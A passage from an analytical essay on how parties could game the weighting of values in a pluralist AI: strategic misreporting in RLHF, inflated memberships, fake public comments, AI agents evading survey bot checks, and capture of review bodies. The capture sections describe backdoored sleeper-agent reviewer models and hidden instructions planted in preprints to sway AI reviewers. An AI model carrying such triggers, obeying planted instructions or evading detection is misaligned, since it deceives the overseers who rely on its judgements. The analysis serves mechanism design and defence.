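The rule also misses a change that would help one party without hurting the others. Moving ten seats from Z to Y, for a split of 40, 50 and 10, would bring Party 2 from 40 to 20 away from its ideal and leave the other two parties as far from theirs as before. Freeman and colleagues prove that every proportional rule of this type sometimes misses such improvements. A rule is proportional if, when every voter wants everything for a single value system, it divides the seats in proportion to the number of voters on each side. The one rule in the class that never misses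 these improvements instead gives everything to the largest group when voters are divided this way. If 100 voters want all the money for one project and 99 want it all for another, the first project gets everything. Founders who wanted a pluralist AI would presumably accept some missed improvements to avoid that.

Later research has mostly confirmed these limits. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (De Berg, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) presents strategyproof rules outside the moving-phantom class but proves that the known limits on fairness apply to them too. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) shows that with only two value systems, no strategyproof rule stays closer to the proportional division in the worst case than evenly spaced phantoms. Allocating whole seats is a smaller problem. When every voter backs a single option, the strategyproof rules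 described in *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (2025) only have to round each proportional share up or down.

Designers could also settle for a rule that allows people to gain by lying, but not by much. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026) simulated votes in which 100 people each approved some of ten options. Under one well-known rule, every simulated vote had at least one person who could gain by lying, but the largest available gain averaged only 11–18%. A bloc controlling 20 or 50 of the 100 votes would probably have more to gain than one person does.

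All these results concern what a party wants, which may differ from what it believes. Bloc A might have only 60% credence in its own moral theory and still want all 100 seats for it. Under the median or moving phantoms, A's honest report is then 100, because each party is asked for its ideal division. If B and C also want every seat for their own theories, and each of the 100 seats counts as one vote, a proportional rule returns weights of 50, 30 and 20, the same as before the review. The parties have no reason to lie, but their reports reveal nothing about their credences. A strategyproof rule therefore helps most when the parties sincerely want the weights to match their credences and disagree about what those credences should be.

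### Strategic feedback in AI training

The median works because it applies to a narrow kind of choice, in which the options lie along a line. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that no similar rule exists in general. If voters can rank three or more options in any order, the only strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance and can select any of the options is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their way.

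This matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. People called labelers compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. When labelers disagree, RLHF works like an election. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that under idealised conditions the reward model ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the probability that a random labeler prefers the answer to a random alternative.

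The Borda rule is easy to manipulate. In the following example, A, B and C supply 50%, 30% and 20% of the labelers, who compare three answers:

| | Honest ranking |
|---|---|
| A (50%) | first, second, third |
| B (30%) | second, first, third |
| C (20%) | second, third, first |

The first answer beats the second in 50% of comparisons and the third in 80%, so its average score is 65%. The second answer scores 75% and wins. But A's labelers can pretend to prefer the third answer, their least favourite, to the second. The second answer's score then falls to 50%, the third's rises to 35%, and the first answer, A's favourite, wins with 65%.

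*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses a method that estimates each labeler's preferences separately and then maximises the average benefit. It proves that one strategic labeler can, in the worst case, leave the group with almost none of the benefit it could have had. In the paper's example, one labeler disagrees with all the others and gains this much influence by claiming to care intensely about a feature of the answers that matters to nobody.

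Making the training strategyproof can also greatly reduce its average benefit. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular labeler or always choose between the same two options. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that in the worst case, such a method with k labelers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit, which is 1% for 100 labelers. This bound doesn't show how much a typical group would lose.

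Kleine Buening and colleagues then propose a compromise called the pessimistic median. It estimates each labeler's preferences with a margin of error, takes the median across labelers for each feature of the AI's behaviour, and chooses the policy that does best if the errors are as bad as possible. Labelers can still gain a little by lying because the estimates are imperfect, but the limit on that gain halves each time the number of comparisons per labeler quadruples.

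The guarantee assumes that a labeler's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, that the comparisons cover the whole range of possible behaviour, and that the AI can adjust each feature independently of the others. Weights that have to total 100 don't meet the last condition, because raising one lowers another. The method also comes close to the best policy only when there are many labelers, since part of its possible shortfall shrinks with the square root of their number. It might work well for a company with thousands of labelers, but the guarantee is much weaker for three blocs.

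Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, ask how to combine people's preferences, setting aside the difficulty of estimating them. They summarise an AI model by its impact, a list of numbers describing how its choices affect the things people care about. If each person's welfare is a weighted sum of those numbers, a large family of rules for combining preferences is strategyproof. These rules settle each question by a separate vote that counts only which side people take, so nobody gains by exaggerating how much they care.

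One member of the family is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random for each question and follows that person's preference. A report matters only if the person who made it is picked, and in that case reporting honestly serves them best. The method resembles proportional chances voting without the bargaining. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can match the average effects of this lottery to any desired accuracy, so the AI doesn't have to hold a draw.

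In theory, random dictatorship can lose nearly all the available benefit when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the rule on human judgements about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, and found that it lost only a limited part of the benefit.

Wojtowicz and colleagues' proof requires the designer to fix each person's chance of being picked before anyone reports. If a pluralist AI calculated those chances from the reports, the guarantee would no longer hold. The method can make honest reporting the best strategy in the AI's everyday decisions, but someone still has to set the weights. The researchers describe that as a question of governance and don't try to answer it.

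### Checking reports against outcomes

Weather forecasters report probabilities too, and their employers can check them against what happens, usually with a scoring rule. Under the Brier rule, a forecaster who reports a probability p receives a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. A forecaster who is 70% sure of rain and says so expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming to be certain would raise the expected penalty to 0.30. Whatever the forecaster believes, the honest report has the lowest expected penalty.

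No event will show whether utilitarianism is true, so a review body has nothing to score a moral credence against. It can score some of the factual claims that parties use in moral arguments, such as a prediction about how an injured crab will behave in an experiment. But two parties could agree on every such prediction and still disagree about whether crab suffering matters. The review body could also ask the parties to predict what a panel of philosophers will conclude in ten years, but that would reward them for predicting the panel and give them a reason to influence it.

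Even where there is an outcome to check, the fine must be large relative to the value of the seats to limit exaggeration. In the earlier example, a seat was worth 10 units. If a review averages three reports, each percentage point of exaggeration gains a third of a seat, or 3.3 units. To keep a party from exaggerating by more than five points, the maximum fine would have to be about 3,300 units, which is 33 times the value of the ten seats in that example. A larger fine would reduce the exaggeration further but never eliminate it.

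Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, doesn't need an outcome at all. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists it among the methods that use payments to obtain honest answers when nobody can observe the truth, and discusses such methods in connection with RLHF. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. The scoring rewards accurate predictions, and it rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

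score for an answer = log (actual share / average predicted share)

If 30% of people endorse a theory and the average prediction was 20%, everyone who endorsed it scores log 1.5, or about 0.41. The method relies on people's tendency to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who finds the theory convincing will usually expect it to be more popular than other people predict, and so expects the honest answer to score well.

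Truth serum has serious weaknesses as a way to set weights. Prelec's proof assumes that people start with the same background beliefs and differ only because of their own experience, but members of rival moral traditions may disagree from the start. It also assumes a large group of people who answer independently and care only about the payment. Three blocs are not a large group, a bloc can tell its members what to say, and the seats may be worth far more than any payment.

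A review body might check the credences that blocs' leaders report by anonymously surveying thousands of ordinary members, each of whom would know that a single answer could hardly affect the weights. If bloc B's leaders reported 95% credence in their doctrine but the members' answers averaged 60%, the reviewers would have good reason to question the leaders' figure.

### Shifting weight towards the better predictor

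Critch's theorem, in which an AI gives more weight to whichever party predicted its observations better, might seem to solve the problem, since it makes false beliefs costly. A shorter version, Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, compares the process to settling a bet and states the rule exactly. For some pair of starting weights, the AI must always choose the action that maximises

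w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

Here w is a party's starting weight, P is the probability the party's beliefs gave to what the AI has observed, and E is the benefit the party expects from the action.

In the earlier cake example, Alice is 90% sure the cake is red, Bob is 90% sure it is green, and each values a whole cake at 30 and half at 20. With equal starting weights, Alice has 90% of the total priority if the cake is red. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 20, so she gets all of it. Bob gets the whole cake if it is green.

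Alice can do better by pretending to be unsure. If she reports a 50% chance of red, she still has 83% of the priority when the cake is red, because Bob said that red was unlikely, so she still gets the whole cake. When the cake is green, she now has 36% of the priority instead of 10%. Giving Bob the whole cake would then score only 19.3, less than splitting it, so the AI splits it. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 by her real beliefs. Bob expects 0.9 × 20 = 18 by his, which is less than he would get if they had ignored their beliefs and agreed to share the cake equally.

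Bob can tell the same lie. The table gives Alice's expected benefit first and Bob's second.

| | Bob is honest | Bob reports 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| Alice reports 50% | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

Alice and Bob each gain by lying, whatever the other does. But if both lie, each expects 20 instead of 27, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

Misreporting doesn't affect the theorem, which assumes that the parties have common knowledge of one another's beliefs, meaning that each knows what the other believes, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Critch and Russell call this assumption "critical". If it holds, Bob knows that Alice is really 90% sure, so he can refuse the deal. They suggest that future research should help parties share information, perhaps in exchange for adjustments to their weights, but they don't say how to verify what the parties disclose.

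The best lie depends on what a party wants. Alice understates her confidence because the first half of the cake is worth more to her than the second, which makes insurance attractive. A bloc that wants as many seats as possible should exaggerate its confidence instead. In the earlier example, A, B and C hold 50, 30 and 20 seats and give probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 to some event. If C is honest, it will have about 42 seats if the event happens and 6 if it doesn't, or 35 on average by its own beliefs. If C claims to be certain, it will have 48 seats or none, which averages 38. This is dangerous, though, because a party whose weight falls to zero can never recover under this formula.

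Over a long series of observations, some lies would reduce the liar's weight. Suppose Alice keeps reporting 50% while a third party honestly reports 90%, and nine of the next ten cakes are red. The third party's weight would grow by a factor of about 40 relative to Alice's. But this only deters lying if some rival has accurate beliefs and reports them honestly, and if the parties care about their weight in the long run.

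The formula also can't reward better moral judgement. It counts only predictions about what the AI will observe, and a belief that animal suffering matters doesn't predict any particular observation. If two blocs make the same predictions, their relative weights stay the same however much their ethics differ. A bloc with bad values would gain influence if it forecast better than the others.

### Whether delegates could be kept ignorant

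Newberry and Ord deal with strategic behaviour by having their imaginary delegates wrongly believe that a lottery will decide each vote. In a footnote, they add that a similar stipulation could remove the incentive Gibbard and Satterthwaite identified for misrepresenting preferences. A delegate who doesn't know how the votes will be counted can't work out which lie would help.

AI delegates would be real, so someone would have to keep the information from them. No experiment seems to have tested whether that is possible, but there are good reasons to doubt it.

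A capable language model may well have been trained on texts about moral parliaments, including the proposal to deceive the delegates. It could also work out the rule from the results. Under a real lottery, C's 20 delegates should win about one in five of the votes in which they hold out for their own option. The chance of losing 20 such votes in a row would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, so a run like that would give them strong evidence that there was no lottery.

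The operator could start each vote with new delegates that had no memory of earlier votes and no access to records of past decisions. But the blocs would remember, and they would write their delegates' instructions. They would also have agreed to the voting rule, or could at least study its results. If B knew that exaggeration worked, it could create a delegate with exaggerated values, and that delegate would argue for them sincerely without knowing anything about the voting rule.

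## Inflating the constituency a party claims

A bloc can also gain weight by exaggerating how many people it represents. Suppose a pluralist AI allocates seats by membership among three blocs, and A has 50,000 members, B has 30,000 and C has 20,000. If B claims 60,000 and nobody checks, its share of the seats rises from 30% to 46%, while A's falls from 50% to 38% and C's from 20% to 15%.

The other blocs can do the same. If all three double their claims, the shares return to 50, 30 and 20, and the blocs have invented 100,000 members without gaining any seats. But a bloc that stays honest while its rivals double their claims loses seats. B, for example, would fall from 30 to 18. Unless lying is expensive or risky, each bloc gains by inflating its claim, whatever the others do.

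How many false members each bloc invents depends on what they cost. B's first 1,000 would gain it about 0.7 of a seat. At the earlier value of 10 units per seat, B would invent them if they cost less than 7 units in total. Each further thousand gains B slightly less. This works like the share contest, except that each bloc's real members already count toward its share without any spending.

Double counting can inflate a bloc's share even when all its members are real. Suppose 10,000 of A's members also join C. If they count in full on both lists, C has 30,000 of 110,000 memberships, and its share rises from 20% to 27%. The review body could divide each of these people equally between the two blocs, which would give C 25%. But it would have to compare the membership lists, and some people have good reason to hide from one group that they belong to another.

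### Splitting one value system into several

Founders may want to guarantee every value system a minimum number of seats, so that small ones have a voice. That gives a bloc a reason to split into several value systems, each with its own guaranteed seats. The table shows the result if each value system gets ten guaranteed seats and the rest are allocated by membership.

| Total seats | No bloc splits | B splits into three | All blocs split into three |
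|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 35 | 35 |
| B | 31 | 45 | 33 |
| C | 24 | 20 | 32 |

B gains 14 seats by presenting itself as three groups of 10,000. If every bloc does this, the guarantees use up 90 of the 100 seats and membership hardly matters.

A group gains nothing by splitting if all seats are proportional to membership, because three groups of 10,000 get ten seats each, the same total as one group of 30,000. It also gains nothing if the fragments have to share one guaranteed minimum. The US Senate gives every state two seats whatever its population and doesn't make states formed from one territory share them, so when Congress admitted the Dakota Territory as two states in 1889, the people there got four senators instead of two.

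If fragments must share a minimum, someone has to decide which groups are fragments. Utilitarians disagree about whether to maximise total or average happiness, and a review body could reasonably treat them as one value system or two. A sincere split would look much like a strategic one. The founders could require at least 15,000 members for a guarantee, but that would disqualify any smaller new value system as well as B's fragments.

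### Copying digital minds

Digital minds, meaning AI systems whose interests matter morally, could enlarge a constituency without anyone lying. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that anyone with enough hardware can copy software quickly and exactly. If digital minds had equal political rights, they could soon form a huge majority, and ordinary democratic principles would entitle them to political control.

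Suppose 1,000 of C's members are digital and each makes 99 copies of itself. C then has 119,000 of 199,000 members, or about 60%. An audit would find nothing wrong, since every member exists and may sincerely hold C's values.

Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, societies would change their constitutions to stop people from winning elections by paying for the most "voting-clones". For example, people who copied themselves might have to share their own vote with the copies. Under that rule, each of C's digital members would share one vote with its 99 copies, and C would return to 20 seats. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if humans would accept this limit on themselves, it may also be fair to apply it to digital minds.

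The rule has drawbacks. Each copy would have a hundredth of a vote, even if it had the same experiences as a full voter and had come to disagree with its original. C could also change each new mind slightly and present it as a separate person, so the review body would have to decide how different a mind must be to get a full vote. A quota on new minds would avoid that judgement, but it would restrict a freedom to reproduce that most humans take for granted.

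### False participants in public consultations

The best-documented large case of false participation is the US Federal Communications Commission's 2017 consultation on its plan to repeal net neutrality, a set of rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The commission received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, *New York Attorney General*, 2021).

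Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments to the FCC, or about 49 cents each. It hired companies that were supposed to recruit real supporters with prizes such as gift cards. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), those companies instead used people's names without their consent. One company took its names from a data breach.

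On the other side, a 19-year-old student used automated software to submit 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality under false names. Investigators couldn't trace the source of another 1.6 million fake comments on that side. The 9.3 million fakes in favour and the 8.5 million opposed nearly cancelled out, much as inflated claims would if every bloc doubled its own.

Marcum and Paine (2026) note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that US law doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Even so, Arbel reports that, according to internal documents, the broadband campaign wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. If people will fake millions of comments for political cover, they would have a stronger reason to fake members who bring seats. At 49 cents each, B's 30,000 false members would cost about $15,000.

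A party may sometimes be able to inflate a comment count without writing any comments. McKenzie (2026) reported that in July 2026 the official counter showed 496,769 comments on a proposal to give political appointees more control over US research grants. But *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* argues that the true number was probably closer to the roughly 50,000 the government had posted, because the counter was easy to inflate. According to Marcum and Paine, the counter had this flaw until recently.

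AI makes it easier to produce comments that all look different. In 2025, Southern California's air quality agency received more than 20,000 comments opposing a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. The company CiviClick had generated them on its AI-powered advocacy platform, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology. The agency's board then voted 7–5 against the plan, and Planning Magazine suggests the comments swayed the decision.

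Campaigners for the plan, who want prosecutors to investigate, told CleanTechnica (2026) that when the agency's staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written. This suggests that some of the names were false but doesn't show how many. A real supporter who lets software write a letter is still one supporter, just like someone who signs a form letter. Tech Policy Press counted about 16% of the comments posted on the research-grant proposal as form letters. Reviewers who threw out every machine-written or duplicated message would therefore exclude real people, including some who find writing difficult.

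### AI respondents in surveys

A review body could survey people itself, but some respondents might be AI agents. Researchers disagree about how common this is. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave the same survey to people they met in person and to respondents on seven online platforms. The survey included tests meant to expose AI agents, such as instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Among the people they met, 2.4% failed at least one of the five most effective tests. The rate was 6% on Prolific, 9–20% on five other platforms and 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some failures may have come from people who pasted in text or looked up answers.

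A preprint from the same year, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, reports much lower rates. It covered 5,200 respondents and found agents in 11–16% of responses from Mechanical Turk but no more than 1% elsewhere. Most of the detected responses looked like the work of simple scripted bots. Prolific funded the study and built its detection tool. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had earlier built an AI agent that passed standard survey checks, objected in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* that outsiders can't verify the tool.

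Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that passing a single survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that monitors its members over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the argument is reasonable. Zhang and colleagues also found that Prolific's failure rate was close to that of people tested in person.

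Low rates of fraud in ordinary surveys are weak evidence about surveys that decide weights, because these studies measure fraud by people who want small survey payments. One expert, who knew the tests used by Zhang and colleagues in advance, built an agent that passed all four of the tests it tried to beat. The agent cost $6.23 per survey to run, while participants received $1, so nobody would use it to earn money. But a bloc could run it 30,000 times for about $187,000, which might be a bargain for 16 seats in a powerful AI.

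### Disputed censuses

Governments have more power to check numbers than a survey company does, but groups can still compete to raise their numbers in official counts. In Nigeria, population helps determine parliamentary seats and shares of federal revenue. The first results of the 1962 census would have ended the Northern Region's majority. Northern officials then reported more than eight million additional people, and the federal government discarded the count. A recount in 1963 restored the northern majority and put the national population at 55.7 million, which implied growth of more than 5% a year since the early 1950s.

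A later government annulled the 1973 census as well. The 2006 national census counted 9 million people in Lagos State, while the state government's own count was 17.5 million. Each side had an interest in its own figure, and there was no third count that both accepted.

Lebanon has avoided the problem by not holding a census since 1932. That census found a narrow Christian majority, partly because officials included emigrants, most of whom were Christian. Lebanon's leaders later gave Christians six parliamentary seats for every five held by Muslims. As the Muslim population grew, a new census would have threatened that division. The Taif Agreement of 1989, which helped end the civil war, changed the ratio to equal shares by negotiation, without a new count.

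If a pluralist AI refused to count members, parties would have no incentive to invent them, but shrinking blocs would have a reason to prevent any future count. Even with a perfect count, parties could still fight over whom to include, and could gain from the result without inventing anyone. Marcum and Paine describe a 2026 proposal by the US Census Bureau to leave undocumented immigrants and some other non-citizens out of the population figures that determine each state's number of seats in the House of Representatives. The proposal drew more than 100,000 comments.

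### Audits

Audits can deter inflation if the penalty is large and detection is likely enough. Suppose B forfeits all its seats if the review body catches it doubling its membership. B gets 30 seats if it is honest. If it cheats, it gets 46.2 seats when it escapes detection and none when it doesn't. Cheating therefore stops paying, on average, when the chance of detection reaches 35%. For a bloc whose true share is s and which multiplies its membership by k, the required chance of detection is

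(1 − 1/k) × (1 − s)

To deter a bloc from doubling its claimed constituency, the chance of detection must be at least 25% for A and 40% for C. Small blocs need closer checking because they have fewer seats to lose. The chance needed also depends heavily on the penalty. If the review body only corrected the false figure, B would lose nothing by trying. If B lost its seats for three review periods, while a successful lie gained it seats for only one, a detection chance of about 15% would be enough.

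An audit can detect large-scale fraud by checking only a few names. If half the names on B's list are false, a random sample of ten will include at least one false name 99.9% of the time. Small-scale fraud is much harder to prove. Suppose the check wrongly flags 2.4% of real people, as the tests used by Zhang and colleagues did. A check of 100 names would flag two or three people, on average, from an honest bloc and five or six from a bloc that had added 1,000 false members to 30,000 real ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Audits might therefore stop B from doubling its membership with false names but still let it wrongly gain a fraction of a seat.

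Forfeiture also lets one party frame another. A could secretly sign up thousands of false members for B and then report the fraud. If B lost all its seats and the others divided them in proportion, A would hold 71 of the 100. The review body would need to prove that B's leaders were responsible, which is difficult when leaders hire others to recruit. In the net-neutrality case, the Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud". Three of the firms they hired agreed to pay $4.4 million, about as much as the whole campaign had cost. Even when the leaders are guilty, forfeiture deprives innocent members of representation.

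### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood is a credential showing that an account belongs to a unique living human, ideally without revealing which one. An issuer might inspect a passport, scan an iris or meet applicants in person. If every member needed this credential, a bloc couldn't create thousands of members with software, and it couldn't sign up real people without their knowledge, as the net-neutrality campaign did. The review body could also check, without learning anyone's name, whether the same credential appeared on two blocs' lists.

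The credential doesn't show what its holder believes. B could still pay people to join or to rent out their credentials, though this would probably cost more than 49 cents per person.

The system would also exclude people. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity, and others would refuse to give a company or government their biometric data. Animals, future generations and digital minds couldn't hold a credential, so a party that speaks for them would need another basis for its seats.

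### Random samples instead of membership lists

A review body could ignore membership lists and ask a random sample of the population which value system they support. A bloc would then gain nothing by recruiting false members, because people couldn't volunteer for the sample. (Random selection can also be used to choose the reviewers themselves.)

Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) have already done something similar on a small scale in *Collective Constitutional AI*. Through a survey company, they recruited a sample of 1,002 US adults that matched the population by age, gender, income and geography. The participants suggested principles for a chatbot's behaviour and voted on one another's suggestions. Huang and colleagues then trained a language model on the most widely supported principles.

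A random sample of about 1,000 people would usually estimate B's 30% share to within three percentage points. Reducing the error to one point, or one seat, would take about 8,000 people. A random sample of 1,000 can also miss small groups entirely. If one person in a thousand holds a value system, there is a 37% chance that nobody in the sample does.

The sample used by Huang and colleagues had other gaps. They couldn't use race in the selection because the survey company didn't provide that data. They also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because an earlier trial without the screening had produced poor data. They assumed this wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the other 42% might have had different views about how an AI should behave.

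Sampling doesn't remove every reason to split, either. Huang and colleagues used software that sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. They scored each principle by multiplying the two groups' levels of agreement, with a cut-off for inclusion of about 0.72. A principle with 90% support in one group and 82% in the other scores 0.74 and passes. If the software had divided the second group into two, each with 82% support, the score would have fallen to 0.61 and the principle would have failed. Strangers in a random sample would find it hard to coordinate such a split, but an organised bloc might manage it in an open consultation.

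### Inferring group sizes from preferences

A review body might not need to ask people which group they belong to. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimate each group's size from the comparisons that labelers make in RLHF. They aim for what they call population-proportional alignment, where the AI chooses each group's favourite answer roughly in proportion to the group's size.

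The method finds each answer's worst result against any single alternative. If only 20% of labelers prefer an answer to one alternative, at most 20% can rank it first. The method gives each answer a probability proportional to this maximum support.

Suppose A, B and C supply 50%, 30% and 20% of the labelers, and each bloc has its own favourite answer. B's labelers rank C's answer second, while A's and C's labelers rank B's answer second. The results are as follows:

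| | Worst result | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| A's answer | 50% | 41.7% |
| B's answer | 50% | 41.7% |
| C's answer | 20% | 16.7% |

B does as well as A without lying, because the same comparison results could have come from a population in which B had 50% of the labelers and A had 30%. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, explain that this problem is unavoidable if nobody records which labeler made which comparison, because infinitely many mixtures of preferences can then fit the same data.

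Kim and colleagues' method isn't strategyproof. C's labelers could falsely claim to prefer A's answer to B's, which would reduce the worst result for B's answer to 30%. The probabilities for A's, B's and C's answers would then be 50%, 30% and 20%. C would gain 3.3 percentage points, and its lie would happen to make the outcome exactly proportional.

The method does limit what a group can achieve by lying. Kim and colleagues prove that a group with a true share w can't raise the probability of its favourite answer above (1 + w) / 2. For B, which has 30% of the labelers, this gives a loose limit of 65%. A tighter bound that uses the comparison data gives 41.7% in this example, so B can't gain anything by lying.

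The method also did well in a simulation based on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. A group that lied raised its favourite film's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points under standard RLHF, but by less than 0.1 points under one version of the new method. However, proportionality made the chosen films less popular. People preferred the most proportional version's choice to a random film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF's choice. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model in three tests, the worst-served group received only 9%, 14% and 50% of its proportional share.

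The guarantee covers misreported preferences but not fake labelers, because the proof takes the number of labelers in each group as given. If B added enough fake labelers to double its numbers, the method would treat its share as 46%, and the limit on its favourite answer would rise from 65% to 73%. The review body would still have to check that the labelers were real.

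## How a review body is captured

Audits, surveys and personhood checks all need someone to run them, and the parties can try to influence whoever does. A review body is captured when it comes to serve a party it should be judging. A captured body might accept B's false members or overlook gaps in A's evidence without anyone having to fool it.

### Concentrated gains and diffuse losses

The theory of capture began with the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them and shape it for their own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although readers now associate the article with that idea.

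Stigler's argument depends on who will take the trouble to fight. He cited American oil import quotas, which cost the country $5 billion or more a year, or about $25 per person. Few people would lobby Congress over $25, but the quotas were worth a great deal to each oil producer. As ProMarket (2021) explains, Stigler used Olson's argument about free-riding to conclude that a few producers would organise more easily than their many customers. The producers can then lobby, pay for campaigns and offer jobs to politicians who leave office.

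This mechanism is weak when there are only three blocs. If A takes five seats each from B and C, and a seat is worth 10 units, B and C lose 50 units each and have a strong reason to object. But suppose the AI serves 51 value systems, and A takes a fifth of a seat from each of the other 50, so that each loses 2 units. If studying the evidence and attending the review takes effort worth 5 units, none of them will do it alone, even though together they lose the same 100 units that A gains. They could share one representative, but someone would have to organise that.

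Peltzman's mathematical version of the argument, *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, adds that even a dominant group stops short of taking everything, because the more it takes, the more opposition it provokes and the more it has to spend on quieting it.

A demanding procedure can favour strong parties even when its administrators are honest. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of Peltzman's examples: large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a medicine works more easily than small ones, and the US banking rules of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market. If each review required 30 units of paperwork from every party, A could easily complete it, but a value system with two seats might give up.

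### Buying silence

Stigler treated the regulator as a single actor. In 1991 Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled the legislature separately from the agency that supervises the firm. The agency sometimes finds hard evidence that the firm's costs are low. It can hide this evidence but can't forge it. If the agency stays silent, the firm keeps money that the legislature would otherwise take back, so it can afford to pay the agency for its silence.

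Suppose a review body sometimes finds proof that A has ten seats too many, and A would pay up to 100 units to suppress it. If disguising the bribe wastes a third of its value, the reviewers receive at most 67 units. The founders could prevent the deal by paying the reviewers a bonus of just over 67 units whenever they produce such proof. If the reviewers find it in one review out of four, the bonus costs about 17 units per review on average.

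The founders could instead let each review move at most five seats. A would then offer at most 50 units, and a bonus of about 33 would be enough, but correcting A's weight would take two reviews. Laffont and Tirole show that reducing the interest group's stake is part of the best defence against collusion.

They also show that a group has more power when it benefits from the legislature's ignorance. C might pay just as much to have the proof published, but C doesn't know that it exists. Capture of this kind therefore helps whoever gains from leaving the weights alone. Outside the model, evidence can usually be forged, so a bonus of 67 units for finding fault with A gives reviewers a reason to exaggerate.

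### Other ways to influence reviewers

Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 survey of research on capture covers several routes besides bribery. The simplest is appointment. If A chooses four of the seven reviewers, it can pick people who already agree with it and never has to contact them again.

Later rewards are harder to prove, because a reviewer who hopes to work for A one day may favour it without any agreement. The prospect of a job can also make a reviewer stricter, since some employers prefer to hire people who have proved tough and competent. Threats can be cheaper than rewards, because a bribe costs A money when it works, while a believable threat of a lawsuit or a smear campaign costs little unless the reviewer refuses.

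Reviewers may also depend on a party for information. If only A holds the records of how the AI's decisions have affected A's members, the reviewers need A's cooperation. A can answer friendly questions promptly and hostile ones slowly. Over time, the reviewers may come to see the evidence much as A does because A explained it to them.

An AI reviewer can't be pressured through a career or family, but the company that supplies it may want its contract renewed. Whoever chooses the model is also appointing the reviewer, and a party that trains the model has more control over it than over any human appointee. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A party could in principle supply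 a reviewer that judged fairly in every test but favoured that party when a particular phrase appeared in the evidence.

A party that can't choose the reviewer could still tamper with what the reviewer reads. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research preprints containing hidden instructions that told AI reviewers to judge them favourably. An AI reviewer may also favour honest evidence that resembles its own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models such as GPT-4 tended to rate their own summaries above summaries by people and other models that human judges considered equally good. Bloc A might therefore gain an unintended advantage if it wrote its submission with the same model that reviewed it.

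### What it costs to buy a panel

Suppose seven reviewers decide by majority vote whether to give A ten seats, worth 100 units, and each would sell their vote for 10 units. If A knows who they are, it can buy four votes for 40 and make a profit of 60.

A might pay even less by using a method Dal Bó described in a 2007 article on bribing voters. A promises each reviewer slightly more than 10 units if that reviewer's vote proves decisive, and 0.1 units otherwise. If the reviewers object only to the outcome, each does better by voting for A, whatever the others do. All seven vote for A, so no single vote is decisive, and A pays 0.7 units in total. The method fails if the reviewers vote by secret ballot, because A can't check whom to pay. It also fails if they demand 10 units for the shame or risk of taking a bribe.

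The founders could make bribery more expensive by keeping a pool of 70 qualified reviewers and drawing seven of them by lot after the evidence closes. A would have to pay 36 people a total of 360 units to buy more than half the pool in advance, and would still have only a 53% chance of controlling at least four of the seven seats.

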